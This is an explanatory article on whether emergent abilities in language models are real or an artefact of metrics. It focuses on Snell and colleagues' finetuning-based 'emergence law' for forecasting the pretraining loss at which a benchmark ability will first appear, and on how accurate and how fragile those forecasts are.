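# Charlie Snell's finetuning method for predicting emergent abilities in language models

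## Do abilities appear suddenly, or do the metrics make them look sudden?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, in units called nats. Developers measure training computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. As they use more computation, the loss falls along a smooth curve, so they can estimate their next model's loss before training it.

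Predicting what the model will be able to do at that loss is much harder. On some tasks, scores rise steadily with scale. On others, all small models score at about chance, and scores start to climb only at some larger scale. Researchers call this second kind of ability emergent.

Charlie Snell is a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when language models will begin to succeed at a task that all current models fail. They gave current models extra training on the task and observed how early the models then began to succeed. Researchers had already been arguing for two years about whether sudden jumps in ability exist at all.

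### The jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of emergence in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected published results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Most of the results came from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights.

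Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² FLOPs). For LaMDA models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters (10²³ FLOPs). Scores on four- and five-digit addition didn't rise until the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Results were similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law. Models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

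Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, best shows the practical difficulty. The largest GPT-3 failed it when given one solved example, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be at fault. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM later passed without the architectural change they had proposed. More scale was enough, but nothing in the earlier failing scores had indicated that it would be.

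The scale at which an ability appears can vary between models, though. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

Wei and colleagues also plotted LaMDA's loss on the correct answers alongside its accuracy for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. On all six, the loss improved even among small models whose accuracy was near chance, so these models were getting better in some way that accuracy did not capture. On the three tasks where the model has to write out an answer, the loss curve also bent at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. They concluded that the loss curves neither explained the jumps nor showed where to expect them.

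### How a metric can make a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) took the same observation much further.

Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of getting a single token right is exp(−loss), so p rises smoothly too. Now suppose the answer is five tokens long and the tester gives credit only when all of it matches. If errors on the tokens are independent, the chance of a match is p⁵. The tester could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. This distance is roughly L × (1 − p) for an answer of L tokens.

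| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |

The model gets an average of 1.5 more tokens right out of five between the first and second rows, and the same again between the second and third. Its exact-match score barely changes over the first step but rises by 30 points over the second.

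p⁵ is as smooth a function as p, but it looks like a jump because it is steep and because tests have few questions. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model whose true accuracy is 0.03% will almost always score zero and appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but they assume independence because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

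"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three ways whether metrics make abilities look sudden. The first test used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI let outsiders query, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size on answers of four or five digits, but rescoring the same outputs by token edit distance showed gradual improvement. With more test problems, every model's accuracy was above chance and fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is arguably stronger evidence than the rescoring, since it shows some ability in the small models without changing the metric. Still, four models give few points for judging the shape of a curve, and none was available between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

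For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics ever showed emergence on an automatic score for sharp jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases: exact string match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. The 92% would be weaker evidence if those two metrics also scored most of the tasks. For tasks where LaMDA jumped under the multiple-choice grade, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, a continuous metric that gives partial credit by adding up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. The jumps disappeared.

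The third test was to produce jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improve steadily with size when measured by average error. But if you count the share of images whose error falls below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seems to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters also showed a jump when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. These results show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models.

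The argument also weakens one of the earlier defences. Wei and colleagues had reported that scores on three writing tasks still jumped under BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that give partial credit for overlapping phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both metrics and found that a small rise in the error rate per token, say from 5% to 10%, makes the scores drop steeply.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper states more cautiously that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it expressly leaves open that language models can have emergent abilities.

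### Replies from multiple-choice tests

The arithmetic case depends on answers several tokens long. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so the p⁵ effect doesn't apply, and the only part of the metric that could create a sudden jump is the cutoff between the top option and the rest. Two groups still found a jump after replacing the cutoff with a probability, which should have removed it if the cutoff were the cause.

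Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, pretrained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. They followed three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, testing checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the three models fell on one curve. On eight datasets, performance improved from the outset. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K maths problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats and then climbed. They repeated the plot for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

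The Brier score did improve before the turning point, but a better score doesn't always reflect knowledge of the answers. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A averages 1.5, and one that always spreads it evenly averages 0.75, in both cases without using any knowledge of the right answer. A fall from 1.5 towards 0.75 therefore shows that a model has become less confident in wrong answers, and only scores below 0.75 show knowledge of the right ones. Du and colleagues think the LaMDA result in the mirage paper has this problem. If Schaeffer's group divided each score by the number of options, as Du and colleagues suspect, then only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, which looks like emergence. Some of the plotted values are low enough to make this plausible, but it is an inference about another group's figure.

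Snell and colleagues ran a similar check on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Scores on both tests stayed flat and then rose, whether measured by accuracy or by a metric based on log-probability.

However, a probability-based metric can use either the correct answer's probability among all the tokens the model could produce or its share among the listed options. A later paper by the critics, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), explains why the difference matters. It traces how multiple-choice scores are calculated for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the correct answer's probability among all tokens. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales, which gives the correct answer's share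 among the options. Accuracy measures whether that share is the largest.

At each step, they measured how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute. On a science test called ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only 40% did after the rescaling. Converting the shares into a Brier score made little difference, while converting them into accuracy lowered the correlations again.

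Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4, it gets the question right when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other three options, but wrong when all of it is on one of them. Even a perfect forecast of the correct answer's probability would therefore not be enough to predict the score. Averaging over many questions doesn't help much, because the effects of probability moving from one wrong option to another don't cancel out.

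This is awkward for the original mirage argument, whose three authors also co-wrote the 2024 paper. They had earlier proposed the Brier score as a remedy for multiple-choice tests, but in the 2024 paper it failed to restore the link to scale. The finding also limits what the replies can prove. A model may learn that an exam question calls for a letter, and raise the probability of A, B, C and D together, long before it can pick out the right one. The raw probability of the correct letter then climbs smoothly while its share among the four stays at 25%. We would expect a late jump in the share from such a model, and that jump is compatible with steady underlying progress. A late jump in the raw probability would be more surprising.

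Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the ability. Du and colleagues hold that a multiple-choice metric has to reflect the ability to tell right options from wrong ones, which seems right, since that is what the exam is for. Wei and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together among smaller models and separated at about the scale where accuracy rose. Models on the flat stretch of MMLU, then, really do lack what the test measures. The 2024 correlations don't show whether that stretch ends abruptly, because noise can produce a low correlation as easily as a threshold can.

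### Luck in the random seed

Nearly all of these curves use one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when you train the same model many times and change only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

They first trained hundreds of small transformers to add. The training examples had up to 35 digits and the test used 40, so a model had to learn a procedure that also works on longer numbers. At many model sizes, some runs could do the longer sums and others mostly could not, with few in between. Someone who trained only one model at each size might therefore see accuracy jump suddenly or rise gradually as size increased, depending on the random seed.

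In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the most common result across runs jumped at a certain model size. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually across that same size, and so did the average score of the successful runs. They counted a run as successful at 20% accuracy. The one real discontinuity came at a smaller size. No run succeeded below a minimum capacity of three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and at that capacity a group of highly successful runs appeared at once. Most runs did not succeed until the models were larger.

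Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create the clusters.

Repeating the experiment with full pretraining runs of large models would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the uppermost layers with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and the rest reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. Every copy of the larger model was already at or above that level with 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test for two peaks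 confirmed it (p < 0.001).

This result is narrower than it may sound. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test is not producing valid answers, so these copies differed mainly in whether they had relearned the format, and only secondarily in what they knew. Rebuilding the top of a finished model is also only a rough substitute for pretraining a new one. The three long runs by Du and colleagues all rose above chance on MMLU at about the same loss, which one would not expect if luck dominated at that scale, although three runs are too few to rule it out. The finding looks solid for small models, but it is still unclear whether seeds matter as much for large ones, and testing that would be expensive.

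### A real jump and a predictable one

According to the mirage paper, people who call an ability emergent mean that it appears sharply and that nobody can predict at what model scale it will appear. People in the dispute often treat these two properties as one. Wei's definition links them with "thus", which implies that an ability must be unpredictable because small models lack it.

Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether it can be predicted. Exact-match accuracy on a five-token sum rises steeply, but the rise can be calculated in advance if we know how the per-token accuracy p grows with scale. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test may rise gradually and still be unpredictable, because the forecaster does not know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the outcome of a single run near the threshold is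 close to a coin toss, but the probability of success changes slowly enough to extrapolate if there are enough runs to estimate it.

Snell and colleagues answer the mirage critique on the second property. They point out that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about may itself be right-or-wrong. For example, a single wrong token can stop a program from working. Knowing that models' edit distance is improving smoothly would be of limited help to a government that wants to know when they will write working malware, because it would still need to convert edit distance into a success rate. They add that a smooth measure may be hard to find for some tasks.

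Snell and colleagues' question therefore remains valid whether or not the jump is an artefact. Using only models that score at chance, they want to predict the pretraining loss at which few-shot scores will first rise above chance. They call this loss the point of emergence. Scores at chance contain almost no information about where it lies, so a forecaster needs some other measurement of the same weak models. Snell and colleagues get one by finetuning the models, which means training them further on examples of the task, and they connect it to the point of emergence with a fitted formula, the emergence law.

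## The finetuning experiments and the forecasts they gave

Snell and colleagues, who published their method at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling, ask the forecaster to estimate the loss at which an ability emerges, using checkpoints that still score near chance. The forecaster should also give a probability distribution over that loss, because noisy checkpoints may not support a single number. The forecaster doesn't have to predict how fast scores rise afterwards.

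Nobody can check such a forecast until stronger models have begun to solve the task, so Snell and colleagues chose tasks where this had already happened and left the stronger models out of the fit.

### Models and tests

The models came from OpenLLaMA V1, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 13B). Its developers trained them on about a trillion tokens of the public RedPajama dataset and published intermediate checkpoints. Snell and colleagues made their forecasts from the 3B checkpoints and checked those forecasts against the 7B and 13B checkpoints.

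Snell and his colleagues used four tests. MMLU and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice exams. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, which the model answers by writing out its reasoning and then a number. In CoLA, the model judges whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable. With five to seven solved examples in the prompt, the 7B and 13B models rose above chance on all four tests by the end of training, but the 3B model did not rise above chance on any of them.

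GSM8K is a borderline case. Three of the 3B checkpoints were already slightly past the point of emergence, judged by the full set of models. But they scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%, so someone who had only the 3B model would have seen no ability on this task.

The researchers then finetuned each 3B checkpoint on the whole training set of each test, on half of it, on a quarter, and so on. They drew two random samples at each reduced size, because a small sample can be unusually helpful or unhelpful. MMLU has no proper training set, so they trained on its test questions and scored the models on its separate validation questions.

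### What finetuning does to the curve

As pretraining loss falls, few-shot scores stay flat and then start to rise. Finetuned models show the same pattern, but their scores start to rise at a higher loss, so weaker models begin to succeed. More finetuning data moves this point to a still higher loss. On CoLA, finetuning on the full training set moved it above the loss of even the weakest checkpoint, so the flat stretch was visible only with smaller samples.

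The OpenLLaMA models also behaved alike at equal loss, whatever their size. Du and colleagues had reported this for prompted models, and Snell and colleagues found that it still holds after finetuning. The method therefore needs much less compute, because a forecaster can use several checkpoints of different strength from one training run instead of training a series of models.

This shortcut works only among models with the same pretraining data, because otherwise equal loss does not mean equal ability, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They rely on *LLMs on the Line*, in which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared how losses on pretraining data and on downstream tasks move together. The pretraining data determined the relationship. Model size, training settings and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) made little difference,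 and neither did replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture without attention. Snell and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might not carry over to such architectures. The Mamba result is somewhat reassuring, but it concerns losses and not the bends that appear after finetuning.

### The emergence law

To locate the bend, Snell and colleagues describe each curve with a simple function:

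Performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss and E is the point of emergence. While L is above E, the max term is zero and performance stays at the floor B. Once L falls below E, performance rises linearly with slope A. Earlier work fitted downstream scores with an exponential curve, which may describe the later rise better, but an exponential has no definite point where the rise begins.

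The second formula, the emergence law itself, describes how the corner moves with the number D of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The constants k, α and C differ from task to task. Since log 1 is zero, C is the point of emergence the formula gives for a single example.

The researchers could observe only scores, not E itself, so they substituted the second formula for E in the first and fitted A, B, k, α and C together to the scores from all the finetuning runs. They gave more weight to runs with little data, because those are closest to the few-shot case. They then set D to the number of solved examples in the prompt and calculated E.

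This illustration uses natural logarithms and invented parameters of k = 0.01, α = 2, C = 1.80, a floor of 25% and a slope of 50 percentage points per nat. Suppose three weak checkpoints have losses of 2.5, 2.3 and 2.1 nats.

| Examples (D) | Point of emergence (nats) | Score at loss 2.5 | Score at loss 2.3 | Score at loss 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.61 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 2.38 | 25% | 29% | 39% |
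| 500 | 2.19 | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| 5 (in the prompt) | 1.83 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every checkpoint in the last row scores at chance, so that row alone doesn't show where few-shot scores will start to rise. The nine scores above it show that the loss at which scores start to rise gets lower as the data shrinks. Extending this trend to five examples with the formula gives a forecast of 1.83 nats for the few-shot case. The forecast includes a drop of 0.36 nats between 500 examples and 5. No measurements support this last drop, which depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

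The shape therefore matters a lot. When Snell and colleagues replaced log D with plain D, the forecasts generally got worse. They compared the two versions on the same four tests they used to show the method's accuracy, which probably makes the logarithmic version look a little better than it is.

The method also treats five examples in a prompt as equivalent to finetuning on five examples. The two aren't obviously equivalent, but the forecast isn't very sensitive to the choice. In the invented case, setting D to 1 gives 1.80 nats and setting it to 10 gives 1.85. In the real experiments, values up to about ten times the number of prompt examples also made little difference.

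An optional refinement also uses the weak models' few-shot scores. These are all near chance, but they rule out any point of emergence that the checkpoints have already passed. Using them requires an extra constant, because finetuning also slightly raises the baseline score, probably by teaching models trivial things such as which answer is most common. The refinement improved the forecasts only marginally.

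### Predicted and true points of emergence

Snell and colleagues found the true points by fitting the first formula to the few-shot scores of all the checkpoints, including the 7B and 13B ones. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point.

| Test | Predicted (nats) | True (nats) | Error | 90% interval (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022, too early | 1.813 to 2.003 |
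| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041, too early | 1.825 to 1.869 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003, too early | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064, too late | 1.712 to 1.804 |

All four forecasts succeeded by that standard. "Too early" means that the forecast predicted the ability would emerge in a weaker model than it actually did. In the best cases, the fits needed only models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

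In Meta's later LLaMA 2 family, the 13B and 34B models trained on the same amount of data and finished at losses of about 1.675 and 1.575, a difference of about 0.1 nats. A forecast that is off by 0.1 nats could therefore be wrong about the required model size by a factor of two or three. The actual errors were smaller, and the CommonsenseQA forecast was almost exact.

The uncertainty estimates did less well. Snell and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to draw many combinations of parameters, favouring those that fit the data well, and took 90% intervals from the spread of the resulting forecasts. The true points for MMLU and CoLA fall outside these intervals, and also outside those from bootstrapping, in which the researchers refitted the law to 1,000 random resamples of the data. If the 90% intervals were accurate and the four tests independent, two or more misses would happen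 only about one time in twenty.

Part of the reason may be that the sampler was unstable until the researchers adjusted a setting that controls how far it moves from the best fit. The width of the intervals depends on that setting, so I trust the central forecasts more than the ranges around them.

### Why would finetuning move the point of emergence?

The emergence law describes the shift but does not explain it. Snell and colleagues looked for a cause by trying several gentler ways of adapting the models to MMLU, using checkpoints of all three sizes.

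One of the finetuning methods tested was LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full finetuning can change every number in a weight matrix separately, while LoRA keeps the matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. At rank 1, the most restricted setting, these are a single column and a single row of numbers. Rank-1 LoRA still moved the point of emergence about as far as full finetuning did.

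Prefix tuning, by contrast, changes none of the model's weights. It trains a few vectors, eight in this case, that go before the input and act like part of the prompt. This raised the scores of models already past the point of emergence but hardly moved the point itself. Increasing the number of solved examples in the prompt from zero to five also hardly moved it.

So a shift may require a change to the weights, and a very restricted change is enough. The evidence that the weights must change is weaker. Larger versions of prefix tuning trained unstably, so a better-tuned version might do more, and Snell and colleagues note that hundreds or thousands of prompt examples might have an effect that five do not.

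The experiments leave two explanations open. Finetuning might bring out an ability that the weak model already has but doesn't show, or it might speed up a change inside the model that further pretraining would have produced anyway.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make a closely related distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching it. Before finetuning, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score exactly the same. They propose to tell the two apart by how much the model has to absorb from the training data. They add up the model's loss on each training answer when it first meets that answer, then subtract the finished model's total loss on the same number of new answers. In an invented example, the loss starts at 1.4 nats per answer and ends at 0.4. If it drops after 5 answers, the result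 is 5 nats. If it drops only after 500, the result is 500 nats, which looks much more like teaching.

*Bits That Count* (2026) used measurements of this kind to show that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of a model's best performance.

Nobody has published this measurement for the OpenLLaMA checkpoints, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The smallest samples that produced a visible rise in the 3B checkpoints often had a few hundred examples, which seems like a lot if the ability was already there. But the rank-1 result suggests that the model needed only a small adjustment. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a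 pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. Rank-1 LoRA is less restrictive, since it trains many thousands of parameters in a 3B model.

The answer may also differ between tests. Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU mainly to models learning the multiple-choice format. Finetuning could plausibly bring out knowledge that a model couldn't express in that format, although the five examples in the prompt also show the format, and they did not help. On GSM8K the model has to work out a number in several steps, so format is a less likely explanation.

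An experiment on much smaller models shows how one missing part can hold back an ability. In a transformer, components called attention heads set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model predicts the next one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list or choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

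For each task, they found the first checkpoint that gave the correct next token and recorded its attention patterns on the prompt. They then ran the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, which still failed, and replaced its attention patterns with the recorded ones. Doing this for only the most important heads, up to 16 of them, recovered most of the difference in performance. The earlier checkpoint could already use the right pattern but had not yet learned to produce it.

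That is a state between having an ability and lacking it. If benchmark abilities depend on parts like this, finetuning might supply the missing part early with a small change to the weights, which would fit the rank-1 result. This is only a guess, because Baherwani and colleagues did not finetune anything and took the patterns from a model that could already do the task. They also say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and harder abilities.

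Theoretical work suggests why finetuning might make abilities emerge sooner. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified attention layer that has to find the one relevant token among T. At the start it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant token gets a weight of only 1/T and learning is slow. As the layer learns what to do with that token, the signal to attend to it gets stronger, and the extra attention speeds up learning in turn, until performance improves suddenly. The time before this happens grows roughly as T√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each token's vector. If the relevant token appears B times in the input, the time falls by a factor of about B. Repeating particular examples across the training data also shortened this time. A finetuning set repeats one kind of problem, so it could have a similar effect,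 but Zucchet and colleagues did not test that.

The Pythia experiments also raise a difficulty for the forecasting method, because the same ability appeared at different times in training runs that differed only in their random seed, and the 3B checkpoints all come from one run. The seed may matter less for benchmark averages. Baherwani and colleagues found that even examples of the same task emerge at different times, and averaging over many questions smooths out such differences. The agreement between the 3B, 7B and 13B curves also suggests that the seed matters less for averages.

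### Ranking two pretraining datasets

If a developer could tell from small models which dataset will lead to an ability sooner, it would not have to train a large model on each one. Snell and colleagues tried this with OpenLLaMA V2, whose training data combined RedPajama, Falcon RefinedWeb (another web collection), and StarCoder (computer code).

Losses are not directly comparable between models with different training data and tokenizers, so the researchers measured both series by their loss on held-out text from C4, a standard collection of web pages. Using only 3B checkpoints, they forecast that MMLU scores would start to rise at 2.254 nats for V1 and 2.311 for V2. The scores actually started to rise at 2.226 and 2.318. The forecasts correctly had V2 emerging at a higher loss than V1, which Snell and colleagues take as a sign that the V2 data is better.

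The result is encouraging but limited, since a coin toss would also put two datasets in the right order half the time. Comparing the datasets by C4 loss is also a problem, because a developer cares about how much compute it takes to reach an ability. V2 models start to succeed at a higher C4 loss, but a dataset with a lot of code might also need more compute to reach any given loss on web text. To rank the datasets by the compute they require, one would have to convert each forecast into compute using that model series' own loss curve.

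### A forecast for coding problems

The four benchmarks were easy by the standards of 2024, so Snell and colleagues also tested the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, using the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With two solved examples in the prompt and one attempt per problem, the two smaller models solved 0.04% of the problems and the 70B model solved 0.16%. After finetuning, the same bend appeared as in the earlier experiments, and it again moved with the amount of data. The fitted law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss of 1.361 nats, around 0.15 nats below that of the 70B model.

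To turn that loss into a model size, they needed a curve relating the two. They read the final training losses of four LLaMA 2 models off a chart published by Meta: 1.75 nats for 7B, 1.675 for 13B, 1.575 for 34B and 1.5 for 70B. Meta trained all four on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the amount of data could be treated as a constant, and the researchers fitted

Loss = a / N^b + c

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving this for N at the forecast loss gave about 325 billion parameters.

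The 90% range was 244 to 509 billion parameters with MCMC and 225 to 830 billion with bootstrapping. The ranges are much closer in nats, at 1.324 to 1.386 and 1.285 to 1.393. The size curve is so flat at that scale that a difference of 0.04 nats at the lower end corresponds to more than 300 billion parameters. Both ranges assume the size curve is correct, although its three constants were fitted to four points and it is extrapolated to more than four times the size of the largest model. The emergence law was fitted to only three models here, the minimum for locating a bend, whereas each benchmark fit used at least six checkpoints.

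Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters. A fair test would need a model several times larger, trained on the same private dataset. The data would have to be the same because the relation between loss and ability depends on it, and LLaMA 2's data was reportedly not chosen with programming in mind. The experiment does show that finetuning moves the point of emergence on a hard task in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

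## How far ahead the forecasts reach, and what later researchers made of them

The main forecasts used every 3B checkpoint, including the ones closest to the point of emergence, and a forecast made that late is of limited use. To find out how much earlier the method works, Snell and colleagues withheld the strongest one, two, three or four checkpoints and refitted the emergence law each time. They looked for the weakest set of checkpoints that still gave a forecast within 0.1 nats of the true point. The forecast's lead is the compute used for the first checkpoint past emergence, divided by the compute used for the strongest checkpoint in that set.

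| Test | Strongest checkpoints withheld | Error (nats) | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2 | 0.076 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 4 | 0.044 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1 | 0.026 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

On MMLU, checkpoints trained with up to about 10²² FLOPs were enough to forecast an ability that first appeared at about 5 × 10²² FLOPs. That lead is short compared with the gap between some models in the same family. Training Meta's 70B LLaMA 2 model took more than five times as much compute as training the 13B model, and none of the four forecasts reached that far ahead.

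The GSM8K lead of 3.9 is the least reliable figure. Three checkpoints were already past the point of emergence, so only the two fits that leave out all three are forecasts. The fit without the three strongest checkpoints narrowly failed, with an error of 0.110 nats, which Snell and colleagues attribute to noise. The fit without the four strongest had an error of 0.044 nats and is the source of the 3.9 figure.

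The method itself probably limits how far ahead the forecasts reach. A weak checkpoint rises above chance only after finetuning on a lot of data. Without the strongest checkpoints, the forecaster loses the runs that showed a bend at small data sizes and has to extrapolate further to reach the handful of examples in a prompt.

### How fragile are the fits?

The tolerance of 0.1 nats is large compared with these leads. In the LLaMA 2 series it corresponds to about 2.6 times the compute, which is more than the leads on CoLA and CommonsenseQA. A forecast on either task could therefore count as successful and still be off by more than the whole lead. The comparison is rough because the amount of compute that corresponds to 0.1 nats differs between model series.

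The 90% intervals that missed the true point did so in opposite directions, with MMLU emerging later than its MCMC interval and CoLA earlier. Shifting all the intervals one way therefore wouldn't fix them; they look too narrow. In the comparison of the two OpenLLaMA datasets, both true points fell inside the MCMC intervals, though V2's was barely inside (2.318 nats, against an upper end of 2.320).

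The appendix to the paper also has a table of refits in which Snell and colleagues left out some of the checkpoints or some of the finetuning data. By a count across that table, 26 of the 71 refits missed by more than 0.1 nats: ten of 18 on CommonsenseQA, nine of 18 on CoLA, five of 17 on MMLU and two of 18 on GSM8K. Many of these refits were deliberately harsh, so this is not the failure rate of the method as they recommend using it. But some small changes had very large effects:

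- On CommonsenseQA, withholding just the strongest of nine checkpoints raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats.
- Using only one of the two random samples at each reduced data size gave a CommonsenseQA error of 0.035 nats, and using only the other gave 1.557.
- On MMLU, withholding the three strongest checkpoints raised the error to 0.664 nats.
- Dropping the two largest reduced data sizes raised the MMLU error to 1.017 nats, while dropping the three smallest lowered it from 0.041 to 0.001.

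The MMLU results are odd because the smallest samples are closest to the few-shot case and so should matter most, as they did on CoLA and CommonsenseQA.

Some failures would be obvious even to a forecaster who didn't know the true value. Without the four strongest checkpoints, the MMLU error was 2.308 nats, more than the true value of 1.814. The forecast must have been either a negative loss, which is impossible, or a loss far worse than that of any checkpoint in the fit. An error of a few tenths of a nat is more worrying, since the forecast can look reasonable. The intervals don't help much in spotting such an error. For the MMLU fit that missed by 0.664 nats, the middle 90% of the sampled forecasts missed by between 0.500 and 0.959.

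A cautious forecaster could repeat the fit with different parts of the data removed and distrust any forecast that changes a lot. Spreading the checkpoints out may also help, since some refits with only three well-spaced checkpoints remained accurate, including both on MMLU.

### Why OpenAI could forecast a thousandfold ahead

Snell and colleagues compared the reach of their forecasts with that of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which was based on models trained with about one-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI was predicting success on programming problems, some of which its smaller models could already solve, whereas Snell and colleagues had only models that scored at chance.

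A simple formula shows how much difference this makes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived it from the way loss falls with model size, and it resembles the one OpenAI used. If the loss on each token of an answer falls towards zero as the same power of the number of parameters N, multiplying the token probabilities gives

Success rate = exp(−c / N^α)

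where c and α are constants for the task. Suppose that −ln(success rate) is 10 for a small model and halves each time the model gets four times larger. The success rates are then 0.005%, 0.7% and 8%. On an ordinary test this looks like a jump, but a forecaster who can measure the first two rates can calculate the third. If both come out as zero, there is nothing to calculate from.

Hu and colleagues therefore tried to measure very small success rates. Their method, PASSUNTIL, lets the model attempt each problem until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 times, and estimates the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. They trained models of 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The prediction was off by 0.05%. Performance on Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task that researchers often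 cite as emergent, also improved smoothly when measured this way.

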